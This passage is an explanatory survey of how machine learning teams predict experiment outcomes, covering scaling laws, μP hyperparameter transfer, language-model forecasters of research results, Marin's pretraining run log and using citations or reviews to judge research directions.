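Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *L*₀ is the loss the curve approaches, and *A* and γ determine how far above *L*₀ the loss starts and how quickly it falls toward *L*₀. They trained models on about 120 billion tokens and used the fitted curves to estimate the loss at 500 billion, instead of running the remaining three quarters or so of the training.

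Suppose a run's loss is 2.70 after 30 billion tokens, 2.60 after 60 billion and 2.52 after 120 billion. The first doubling lowered the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, or 80% as much. Under this formula the ratio stays the same for every doubling, so the next two should lower the loss by 0.064 and 0.051, to about 2.40 at 480 billion tokens.

Small measurement errors become much larger in the prediction. If the loss at 120 billion tokens had been measured as 2.53, an error of 0.01, the prediction would have been about 2.45, an error of 0.04. A real fit uses many points, which averages out much of the noise, but two recipes that differ by 0.01 at the end of a run are still hard to tell apart this way.

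The formula also has to suit the training method. Zhou, Xing and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so a short run was the same as the first 120 billion tokens of a long one. Many developers lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, at a pace that depends on its planned length. A short run with that schedule differs from the beginning of a long one, so extending its curve would give the wrong answer.

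Li, Jamieson and colleagues warn that assumptions about a curve's shape are often hard to verify, and that methods relying on them can do much worse when the assumptions are wrong. Some newer methods don't assume a formula for the curve. Abraham and colleagues mention one that uses a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables of data to forecast a partly trained model's final accuracy.

### Scaling laws and the model ladder

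A scaling law extends the same idea to models of different sizes. It predicts the loss from the total compute *C*, provided that the model size and the amount of text grow together in a fixed way:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The table shows made-up results for two recipes, each at three sizes.

| Compute | Loss with recipe A | Loss with recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
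| 100 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.62 | 2.60 |

Recipe A's loss falls by 0.40 with the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.24 with the second, or 60% as much. Under the law, this ratio is the same for every tenfold increase, so 10^(−α) is 0.6 and α is about 0.22. The next drop is 60% of 0.24, or 0.144, which gives the prediction of 2.62. All the remaining drops, including this one, add up to 0.36, so *L*∞, the lowest loss the recipe could reach, is 2.40.

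Recipe B has a higher loss than A at all three sizes, but its loss falls faster as size increases, and the law predicts that B will have the lower loss at 1,000 units. A team that had tested only one small size would have chosen A. But the prediction is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If B's third loss had been 2.775 instead of 2.77, its predicted advantage would have shrunk from 0.020 to 0.009.

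If the run with 1,000 units takes 30 days, the same cluster can train the three small models for one recipe in 3.3 days. Comparing the two recipes then takes about a week instead of two months.

Developers therefore often increase the size of their models in a series of steps called a ladder. Before training each larger model, the team predicts its loss from the smaller ones. If the result matches, the team moves up a step. If it doesn't, there may be a bug, or a setting that worked for small models may have stopped working, and the team finds out days into the project instead of weeks into the main run. Each step also adds a data point to the fit and shortens the next extrapolation.

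Zhou, Xing and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best learning rate for larger ones. They trained models with 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion weights, choosing from seven learning rates, and found the best rate for each combination of model size and amount of training text. According to their fitted formula, doubling the number of weights lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the training text lowers it by about 22%. They then used the formula to set the learning rate for models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens.

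This may not have saved much compute. If they ran all 28 combinations, and compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the small runs together used about 90% as much as the 12-billion-weight run. But the largest small run used only 6% as much, so a team with enough machines could run them all at once and have the answer in a small fraction of the time the large run takes. The team could also reuse the formula for later models of the same type.

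A scaling law holds only for a fixed recipe, so every new recipe needs its own series of runs. This is a bigger problem in post-training. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the Athanor campaign, note that researchers can fit similar curves for reinforcement learning with a fixed recipe, but that no known law stays stable when the recipe changes. Their agents changed the recipe in almost every trial.

### Settings that carry over to a larger model

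In a standard network, the best learning rate for a small model usually isn't the best for a large one. If it were, researchers could skip the series of sizes. Suppose every input to a layer is 1, and one training step raises every weight by 0.001. In a layer with 128 inputs, the output changes by 0.128. In a layer with 8,192 inputs, it changes by 8.192. The wide layer adds up 64 times as many small changes, so a step that is right for the narrow layer is far too large for it.

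The maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules that corrects for this. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules for Adam, a common optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. The main rule is to divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the network's width. In the example, the wide layer gets a learning rate 64 times lower, and its output also changes by 0.128. The output layer gets smaller starting weights and a lower learning rate, and the attention scores are divided by the width rather than its square root. These rules keep the effect of each training step on every layer about the same at any width.

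Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. With the standard setup, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192. With μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

They then tried it on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They tuned the settings on a version with 40 million weights, copied them to one with 6.7 billion and trained the large model once. It beat OpenAI's published results for its own model of that size and came close to those for the model with 13 billion weights. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining run. Because the large model had about 170 times as many weights, that is enough compute for about 12 full-length runs of the small one, or many more short ones.

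About 7% of a 30-day run is two days on the same cluster. Each small model can also run on a single GPU, so a sweep can use scattered machines that would be useless for the main run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, so the alternative to a small-scale sweep is often no tuning at all.

Yang, Hu and colleagues noted that the learning rate, its schedule and the scale of the initial weights carry over, but settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, may not. Settings tuned on one dataset may also fail on another. Their theory covers width, while the evidence for depth, batch size and training time comes only from experiments. Depth may be a particular problem, since *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found in tests on image classifiers that μP settings worked well for wider models about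 as deep as the small one, but not for a much deeper model.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues found the strongest recent evidence against μP when they compared it with their fitted formula. Their models used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. They tuned a model with 2 billion weights, applied the μP rules and their extensions for depth and training length, and trained the same two large models as before. The models that used the fitted learning rate scored clearly higher on tests of academic knowledge in English and Chinese, even at 4 billion weights, where only the width had changed.

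They suggest that μP had little to correct. Its purpose is to make every part of the network learn at a suitable rate, but in their models the updates were already about the same size in every layer. Tuning the learning rate separately for four parts of the network gave no real improvement either. They tested only two large models, both of the same design, so this doesn't show that μP fails in general, but it does show that developers should compare it with a single, well-chosen learning rate before relying on it.

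*IMU-1* (2026), a report on pretraining small language models with less data, uses μP but says its developers haven't checked whether all their changes also help at larger scales. Hugging Face tested grouped attention for SmolLM3 on a model of the final size. This removed any doubt about the effect of model size, but not about the effect of training length. Tests at full size are practical for a model with three billion weights but would be very expensive for a leading model.

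The same idea works for other choices. *αTransfer* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoReMi, that used a model with 280 million weights to choose the mixture of training text for one with 8 billion. The paper also reports that the best proportions for merging several models carry over from small models to large ones of the same family. That could help agents like those in the Athanor campaign, which had to score every merge at full size.

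### Predicting a result without running anything

A language model may be able to predict an experiment's result in seconds, because it was trained on thousands of papers about what worked and what didn't. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. From descriptions of both ideas, without their results, the model predicted which would win on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, it was right 77% of the time. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance, even with the same related papers.

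They also recruited 25 language researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the fine-tuned model was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about seven points, so the gap could be partly luck. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement, much less than they would on a project of their own.

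On unpublished projects, some based on ideas from an AI system, the fine-tuned model was right 63.6% of the time, so it may do worse on ideas that haven't been peer reviewed, which are the ones a research agent would need to judge. Fine-tuning seems to matter more than the size of the model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on pairs from public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without the training.

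Agents mostly need to choose between pieces of code rather than published ideas. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks, some of which take up to nine hours to run. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the better program 61.5% of the time after reading a report on the data. When it had to rank several programs at once, its first choice was right only 31% of the time. Even so, an agent that predicted first and ran only the promising programs found good solutions six times as fast as the standard agent and ended with scores about 6% higher.

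Newer models are better at predicting experiment results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five frontier models to predict the score after each of 288 changes to solutions for small machine learning contests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real results shared about half of their variation. In 82% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. All five models underestimated the size of large changes.

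Bansal and colleagues estimate how much this would help an agent that runs only its top-ranked idea. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, that idea's gain over the average idea is on average √R² times the best idea's gain. That fraction is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

This probably overstates how well the models would choose in a real search. For half of the changes, the researchers asked a model for a plausible idea that would make the score worse. In a real search, every idea is meant to improve the score, so good and bad ideas are probably harder to tell apart. Each run also lasted at most 15 minutes, so each prediction saved little time. Bansal and colleagues didn't test language model training runs, where a good forecast would save the most time.

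Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, did include such runs. They collected 2,653 experiments on pretraining, post-training and the speed of running a finished model, which used about 172,000 GPU-hours in total. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would improve the result, either with no records or with records of earlier experiments in the same setting. They scored its ranking of the changes using a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The table shows average GPU-hours, calculated from their totals.

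| Type of experiment | GPU-hours per experiment | Earlier records | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model faster | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Pretraining, 100 million weights | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
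| Reinforcement learning on code, 7 billion weights | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Records helped more than a better predictor did. In one pretraining setting, the weakest of 13 language models ranked the changes better with records than the strongest did without them. Records from other settings helped less, but still raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pretraining settings.

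Similar changes can have opposite effects in different settings. For example, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would help the nanochat model, because similar changes had helped other models. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 had predicted the result almost exactly without any records.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then had the model choose three experiments out of every 16. With records from the same setting, the gain lost by missing the best experiment fell by 58% on average. Running three experiments instead of 16 uses about 80% less compute. For the reinforcement-learning experiments, that would save about 5,300 GPU-hours per batch, but the team would still have to wait for the three chosen experiments, which take around two days each on eight GPUs.

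The pretraining models in this study had at most 190 million weights, so the forecasts replaced small experiments rather than large ones. A developer would still need a scaling law or a similar method to extend the forecasts to a full-size model.

The predictions made with records were also weakest for reinforcement learning on code, the type of experiment that used the most compute. The model had only 34 records of it, compared with 457 for the type that used the least, so the cause may have been the lack of records rather than the difficulty of the task. But slow experiments that use a lot of compute produce records slowly. At 407 GPU-hours each, 457 records would take about 186,000 GPU-hours, two thirds as much as SmolLM3's whole pretraining run.

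## When do small experiments mislead, and what can only a full pretraining run show?

Small experiments mislead when the best choice changes with the size of the model or the length of the run, or when a fault appears only in large models. They also mislead when models with similar losses have very different skills, or when a team tests many options and picks one that scored best by chance. A full pretraining run exposes most of these errors, but at different times. An unstable design may break down in the first tenth of the run, while a mistake in the training data can stay hidden until the end.

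### The best choice can change with size

When text is scarce, developers train on the same text many times. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared repetition counts on text derived from Wikipedia. A model with 35 million weights reached a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. But a model with 80 million weights had a loss 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36. That gap is wide, since its loss with 16 repetitions was only 0.008 higher than with 24. Larger models probably memorise repeated text sooner.

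More careful measurement of the small model wouldn't have helped. Call the two options *a* and *b*, and suppose *b* gives the small model a lower loss. Let δ be the change in an option's loss between the small model and the large one. The ranking reverses if

$$\delta(b)-\delta(a) > L_{\text{small}}(a)-L_{\text{small}}(b)$$

Suppose *b*'s loss is 0.02 lower than *a*'s at the small size. If moving to the larger size lowers the loss by 0.30 with *a* but by only 0.25 with *b*, then *b* ends up 0.03 behind. Repeating the small experiment measures *b*'s initial lead more accurately, but measuring how much more *a* improves with size requires training larger models.

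Small experiments are a little more reliable for changes to a network's design. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Transformer and 19 variants, each with a published change to the design, at 1.2 billion weights. They scored every model by its average accuracy on 12 tests, then repeated the baseline and 12 of the variants at three billion weights. Seven variants that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size finished training at the larger one, and all seven still beat it. The two harmful variants that finished were still harmful.

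But the order of the seven variants changed. The first and sixth at 1.2 billion weights swapped places at three billion. The rank correlation between the two sizes was negative, though far from statistically significant. Each variant had only one run at the larger size, so noise may explain part of the change. The small test could reject bad changes but could not identify the best of the good ones.

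Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, warns that the benefits of a new design or dataset often shrink as the compute budget grows. The team therefore tested changes on models of increasing size before adopting them. Most of the architecture tests used 100 to 200 training tokens per active weight (a weight used to process a given token). The final base model had about 35 billion active weights and trained on 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 865 per active weight. That is four to nine times as many as in most of the tests, so the tests checked the effect of model size much better than the effect of training length.

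Zhou, Xing and colleagues found that the best learning rate also falls as runs get longer. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, gives a rule for this on its model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The rule multiplies the learning rate by (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3 when a run grows from *T*₀ to *T* tokens, so a run 1,000 times as long would use about an eighth of the learning rate.

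A small test can also mislead if it measures efficiency in arithmetic operations rather than training time. Microsoft AI compared its chosen design, which alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, against a version with experts in every layer. The alternative was 3% more efficient in operations but 18% less efficient in training time, so ranking the designs by operations would have favored the slower one.

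### Some faults need a large model

Zhao and colleagues tested HybridNorm, a variant that changes where the network rescales its internal values. It was one of two variants whose gains at 1.2 billion weights remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. At three billion weights, all three HybridNorm runs failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000, when their calculations stopped producing valid numbers. Shortly before the failures, the size of the gradients looked the same as the baseline's.

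Zhao and colleagues attribute HybridNorm's breakdown to a known weakness of this kind of rescaling, which lets internal values grow with the number of layers. The small model had 24 layers and the large one 28. The researchers used the same training settings for every variant, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the breakdown. Two other variants also broke down at the larger size, one only at step 18,300, but both had already done badly at the smaller size.

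Researchers can sometimes provoke such faults in small models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced two of them by raising the learning rate. Both had been reported in large models but not in small ones with the same settings, and the remedies that had worked at large scale also worked in the small models. In two cases, growth in the model's internal values and gradients signalled the instability before it appeared. This helps a team that knows which fault to look for, but offers less protection against one that nobody has described yet.

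### Similar loss, very different skill

Two of the failed variants had losses close to the baseline's. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the usual way of weighting earlier tokens, had a final loss 2.4% above the baseline, but its average test accuracy was 16 percentage points lower. Scalable softmax, another replacement for the usual weighting, had a loss 3% higher and accuracy six points lower. A third variant, which changed how layers pass information to one another, also had accuracy six points lower, but its loss was 13% higher.

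Ranking the variants by loss would have put sigmoid attention well ahead of the third variant, although sigmoid attention's accuracy was ten points lower. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch mainly in variants that change the output of attention, so the loss is still a reasonable guide for many other decisions. To reduce the mismatch, Microsoft AI measured the loss on held-out material covering a broad range of subjects and tasks. This makes the loss reflect the skills the developer wants more closely, without requiring the model to write out answers.

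### The luckiest of many equal candidates

A search that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to overestimate how good it is. Suppose two models are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The two scores differ by 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, on average, so the higher one is on average 0.56σ above the true value. This bias grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly.

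Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times with different random starts and measured a σ of 0.21 percentage points. The table uses that σ for candidates that are all exactly as good as the baseline.

| Equal candidates | Expected best score above the true value | In percentage points, with σ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.39 |
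| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.67 |

On Hugging Face's short benchmarks, where σ was about 1.6 points, the top scorer among 100 equally good candidates could appear four points better than it is. That is an upper estimate, because candidates that answer the same questions share some of the error.

Testing 19 changes that have no effect at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95¹⁹). But noise doesn't explain all the results in this study. Luck alone would lift the best of 19 by about 0.4 points, but the actual best gained 0.93. Six variants beat the baseline by more than 2σ, when chance would produce fewer than one on average. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so the borderline cases are uncertain.

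Selection still finds better candidates when they differ in quality. If the true differences have standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation σ, then on average a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + σ²) of the winner's apparent lead is real. Half the lead is luck when *s* equals σ, and most of it is luck late in a project, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

The solution is to measure the winner again, and how long that takes depends on where the noise comes from. The Athanor agents could rescore a finished model in 26 minutes. If the noise comes from training, someone has to train the model again. That took Zhao and colleagues 16 hours for a model with 1.2 billion weights and about three days, on twice as many chips, for one with three billion. Retraining a leading model would take another full pretraining run.

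### Does post-training really lack a quick proxy?

Zhou and colleagues say post-training has no quick proxy like the shared loss in pretraining contests. But they acknowledge that pretrained models with similar losses can differ in skill, so the two stages differ less than they first appear to.

Their own agents did use a quick proxy, a small validation set in each reinforcement-learning job on which the model's answers scored between 0 and 1. Agent 3 used this set for early checks on its fix for repetitive answers. The average over five tasks fell from 0.27 to 0.25 with the agent's first method and rose from 0.27 to 0.38 with its second. That rise correctly predicted a rise in the full score. The set didn't include the sixth task, a text game, and it couldn't have distinguished two good recipes half a point apart.

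If the recipe stays fixed, long reinforcement-learning runs also give early signs of how they will turn out. Microsoft AI reports that its benchmark scores rose log-linearly over thousands of steps, meaning they rose by about the same amount with each doubling of training. A team that has seen such a curve in an earlier run can tell well before the end of a new run if it falls below that curve.

### What a team learns during a long run

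Marin has published an unusually complete record of a pretraining run. In its account of an earlier model with eight billion parameters, the team describes a "Tootsie Roll" process in which it began training without fully knowing the best recipe and changed the recipe along the way.

Marin's next model had 32 billion weights and mostly reused the smaller model's recipe. The team watched the training loss, the validation loss, and the sizes of the gradients and weight updates. Each training step used about 34 million tokens.

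| Training step | What the team saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 to 21,010 | Its spare chips became scarce | Cut the batch slightly, then moved to other chips |
| First 70,000 | More sudden spikes in the loss than the smaller model had shown | Limited the size of the gradients at step 56,400 |
| 72,200 | Spikes continued | Limited the size of each update |
| 80,000 | Spikes that no limit could prevent | Tried two rescues, then changed the attention mechanism |
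| About 190,000 | The training loss shifted but the validation loss didn't | Traced the shift to poorly shuffled data |
| After 192,000 | A mathematics score 22 points below the weakest comparable model | Found test questions in the training data and restarted from step 160,000 |

The spikes had looked harmless because the model recovered quickly from each one. Marin also noted in its log that the model was far ahead of the team's other test models for the same amount of computation. That comparison was an encouraging sign of quality but gave no warning of instability, and the models differed in data and batch size.

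At step 80,000, the team rebuilt the optimiser's stored state and then tried the Muon optimiser, but each helped only briefly. The team then added QK-Norm, which rescales the query and key vectors in attention before comparing them, and kept the rest of the trained weights. The loss rose at once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (300 steps), and stopped spiking.

Marin considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because its smaller model and a trial run of a 70-billion-weight model had both been stable without it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, QK-Norm raised accuracy by about half a point at 1.2 billion weights, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. QK-Norm would therefore have looked like a minor improvement in a small experiment, although its main value to Marin was preventing a failure that small models didn't have. Other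 teams have trained larger models without it, so better settings might also have prevented the failure.

The two late problems came from the data. A shuffling method had put related passages close together, and an old cached file contained questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test. The contamination lowered the GSM8K score, probably because the model had learned the questions in one format and the evaluation used another. Marin discarded the last 32,000 steps and repeated them with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data. The repeat used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the final total. It raised the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1 and the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2.

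### Bad news arrives before good news

A long run produces evidence from its first hour, and one breakdown can show that a recipe is unstable, as HybridNorm's did after 8% of the planned steps. Showing that a recipe is stable takes the whole run, because a spike could still come later. A bad pretraining decision therefore has a shorter verification latency when it causes an obvious failure.

The loss is the easiest result of a full pretraining run to predict early. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had published a forecast of 2.252 before training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active. The run finished about a month later with a slightly better loss than forecast. One success doesn't show how accurate such forecasts usually are, but publishing the number first meant the team couldn't adjust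 it afterwards. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tests another approach by fitting a curve to the completed part of a run and comparing the predicted endpoint with the real one.

Other researchers try to catch breakdowns sooner. Marin noticed that unusually large updates always came before spikes in the loss, but acting on that signal only made the spikes smaller. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) proposes monitors that look for the causes of instability before it appears in the loss. Early warnings matter because full runs are expensive. The paper cites DeepSeek-V3, whose final run used 2.788 million GPU-hours at a rental cost of about $5.6 million, not counting the earlier research and ablations.

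### What agents do during a run

Agents are already useful when a run fails. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

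Shorter stops could save a lot of compute in pretraining. Microsoft AI trained its base model on 8,192 GPUs. A fault that stopped a cluster of that size for two days would waste about 393,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole SmolLM3 run used, while a two-hour stop would waste about 16,000. Even without a crisis, runs lose time to faults and interruptions. According to *mai 1*, a set of notes on the Microsoft report, the pretraining run reached 90% goodput, meaning that 90% of its time went to useful training. In a 30-day run, the other 10% would be three days.

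Agents are also improving at choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and because the judge was also Claude. Many of the sessions involved problems like Marin's, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

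None of this evidence covers an agent that chose the recipe for a large pretraining run or decided whether to abandon one. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Marin's team had to make both judgements at step 80,000, with 2.7 trillion tokens of training at stake.

Agents could probably have prevented one of Marin's late surprises by searching the training data for GSM8K questions before training began. Athanor's software does a similar search, and removes any training example that contains at least half of a benchmark question's 13-word sequences. No search of the data would have revealed the instability, which became unmanageable only after 80,000 steps at full size.

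## How can a research direction be judged when its payoff comes years later?

Nobody can measure the value of a research direction in its first years, so people and AI systems judge it by earlier signs, such as results on small problems, other researchers' opinions and citations. These signs can mislead, because a good direction may produce nothing useful until computers become faster or someone invents another part that it needs. AI models have learned to predict which papers researchers will cite, and the best of them choose short experiments at least as well as experts do, but nobody yet knows whether they can pick a direction that will prove useful years later.

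### Three directions that paid off

| Direction | Starting paper | First large language model result | Example of use at full scale | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | January 2017 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 33 years |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | September 2019 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 5 years |
| Muon optimiser | October 2024 | Early 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |

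A mixture of experts can have more weights without doing more arithmetic, because each token passes through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton published the idea in 1991, when networks were so small that there was little arithmetic to save. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it to build language models with up to 137 billion weights. These were an older kind of network, as the Transformer appeared five months later. Developers also needed fast connections between chips, and ways to stop a model from sending nearly every token to the same few experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

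Learning from human preferences became useful for chatbots only after language models improved. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which they preferred. They trained one model to predict these choices and rewarded a second model for behaviour that the first one rated highly. About 900 comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The same method can train a chatbot only if the chatbot already writes well enough for people to have a useful preference between its answers. By 2022, OpenAI had found that people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

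Muon spread much faster than mixture of experts because its benefit shows in almost any training run, including the short runs of the NanoGPT speedrun, where it first appeared. Mixture of experts gives little benefit in a small model, so a small test in the 1990s would have been accurate for that model but misleading about larger ones.

The length of each wait depends on which paper the count starts from. Mixture of experts took 33 years from the 1991 paper but only eight from the 2017 one. The table includes only successes. It overstates the case for patience because it omits directions that failed, and it understates how long success takes because it omits directions that will succeed but haven't yet.

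Suppose 5% of new directions eventually pay off, and 90% of the successes get a promising result on a small problem within a year. If 80% of the failures also get one, a direction with a promising early result has only a 5.6% chance of paying off. Someone who studied only the successes would see the 90% and mistake the early result for a strong sign.

### Why there is so little to learn from

An AI system could in principle learn to choose research directions the way it learns to solve mathematics problems, by trying many and getting a reward for the good ones. This is hard, according to the online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, because the outcomes are few and come long after the idea.

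Suppose a researcher picks the better of two directions 60% of the time. Showing that this is better than guessing, at two standard errors, takes about 100 choices. Checking them one after another takes a little over eight hours if each check takes five minutes, and 500 years if each takes five years. A hundred laboratories choosing at the same time could finish in five years, but they would get only one round of results. Each comparison also requires someone to pursue the direction the researcher rejected, which seldom happens.

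Credit is hard to assign even when a direction succeeds. Preference training contributed to ChatGPT's success, but so did a large pretrained model, example conversations written by people and a free chat interface. A reward based on that success would go to all of these, and to whatever else OpenAI was doing at the time.

### Citations as a training signal

Citations are the easiest substitute to collect in large numbers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to make 720,341 pairs from the same field and year, each with one paper clearly more cited than the other. They showed a language model the titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. The table gives the results for a model with 30 billion weights. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper both when it was listed first and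 when it was listed second.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the training period, ranked by citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs published in 2025, ranked by citations | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 conference submissions, ranked by review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs, ranked by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version of the model trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so some of what it learned applies across fields. The gains remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, which suggests that the model wasn't just recognising famous groups.

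But GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6% on the main test, about one standard error below the trained model. On computer science papers it beat the trained model, 87.5% to 83.5%. *FAME* (2026), however, found on 3,200 papers that untrained models couldn't reliably tell high-impact research from ordinary work. The results may differ because Tong and colleagues used only pairs of papers with a clear gap in citations.

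The larger problem is that the labels were assigned early. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its total expected future citations, but they could count only the citations it already had, and the papers from 2025 had been out for less than two years. A direction that needs a decade to pay off could easily get the wrong label that early, and they acknowledge that their method can miss papers whose influence comes late. Trehan and Chopra (2026) also point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citations reflect a laboratory's visibility and a journal's prestige.

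Choosing papers by extreme citation counts also exaggerates their value, as picking the top score in a sweep does. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a simple model in which the real share of a paper's citation lead equals the square of the correlation between citations and true value, so with a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of the lead is real.

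Tong and colleagues also used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. Three other language models chose its ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. Most of that gain didn't depend on citations, because training with an untrained judge already gave 73.0%. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the test shows only that the model learned to write proposals that other models choose more often.

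### Reviewers' scores as a training signal

Peer review takes months instead of years. *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards a model for matching the average score that several human reviewers gave a paper. *ReviewGuard* (2026) addresses the problem that reviewers often reject papers that later collect many citations. It first trained a model on 20,861 papers and their reviews, then rewarded it for ratings that agreed with later citations.

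Reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, summarise two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In a rerun, a new committee would have rejected around half of the accepted papers.

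A model that learns from thousands of decisions can average out much of this randomness, but not the opinions that most reviewers share. If a whole field thinks a direction is a dead end, a model trained on its reviews will learn the same judgment. Journals' publication decisions are plentiful but have the same weakness. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that a model learned more from such decisions by direct fine-tuning than by reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the reverse of the usual result on tasks with checkable answers.

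### Do models choose what researchers choose?

Another approach is to choose a past cutoff date, ask models for research ideas, and compare them with what researchers published afterwards. *HindSight* (2026) uses a cutoff of June 2023 and looks for matching papers from the following 30 months. The model it tested had training data up to December 2023, which may include some of those papers.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) ran a much larger version. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models, and compared these with papers from January to August 2026. A language model summarised each document under five headings, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. The summaries were then compared heading by heading, with rarer matches given more weight. As a human baseline,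 the researchers measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another.

On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often found the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. Neither a map of the field nor up to 17 times as many agents helped much. Newer models didn't do better. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, reached 44% of the human level on ideas at its best, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, reached 17%. Both are cheaper models, and their developers' strongest models might do better.

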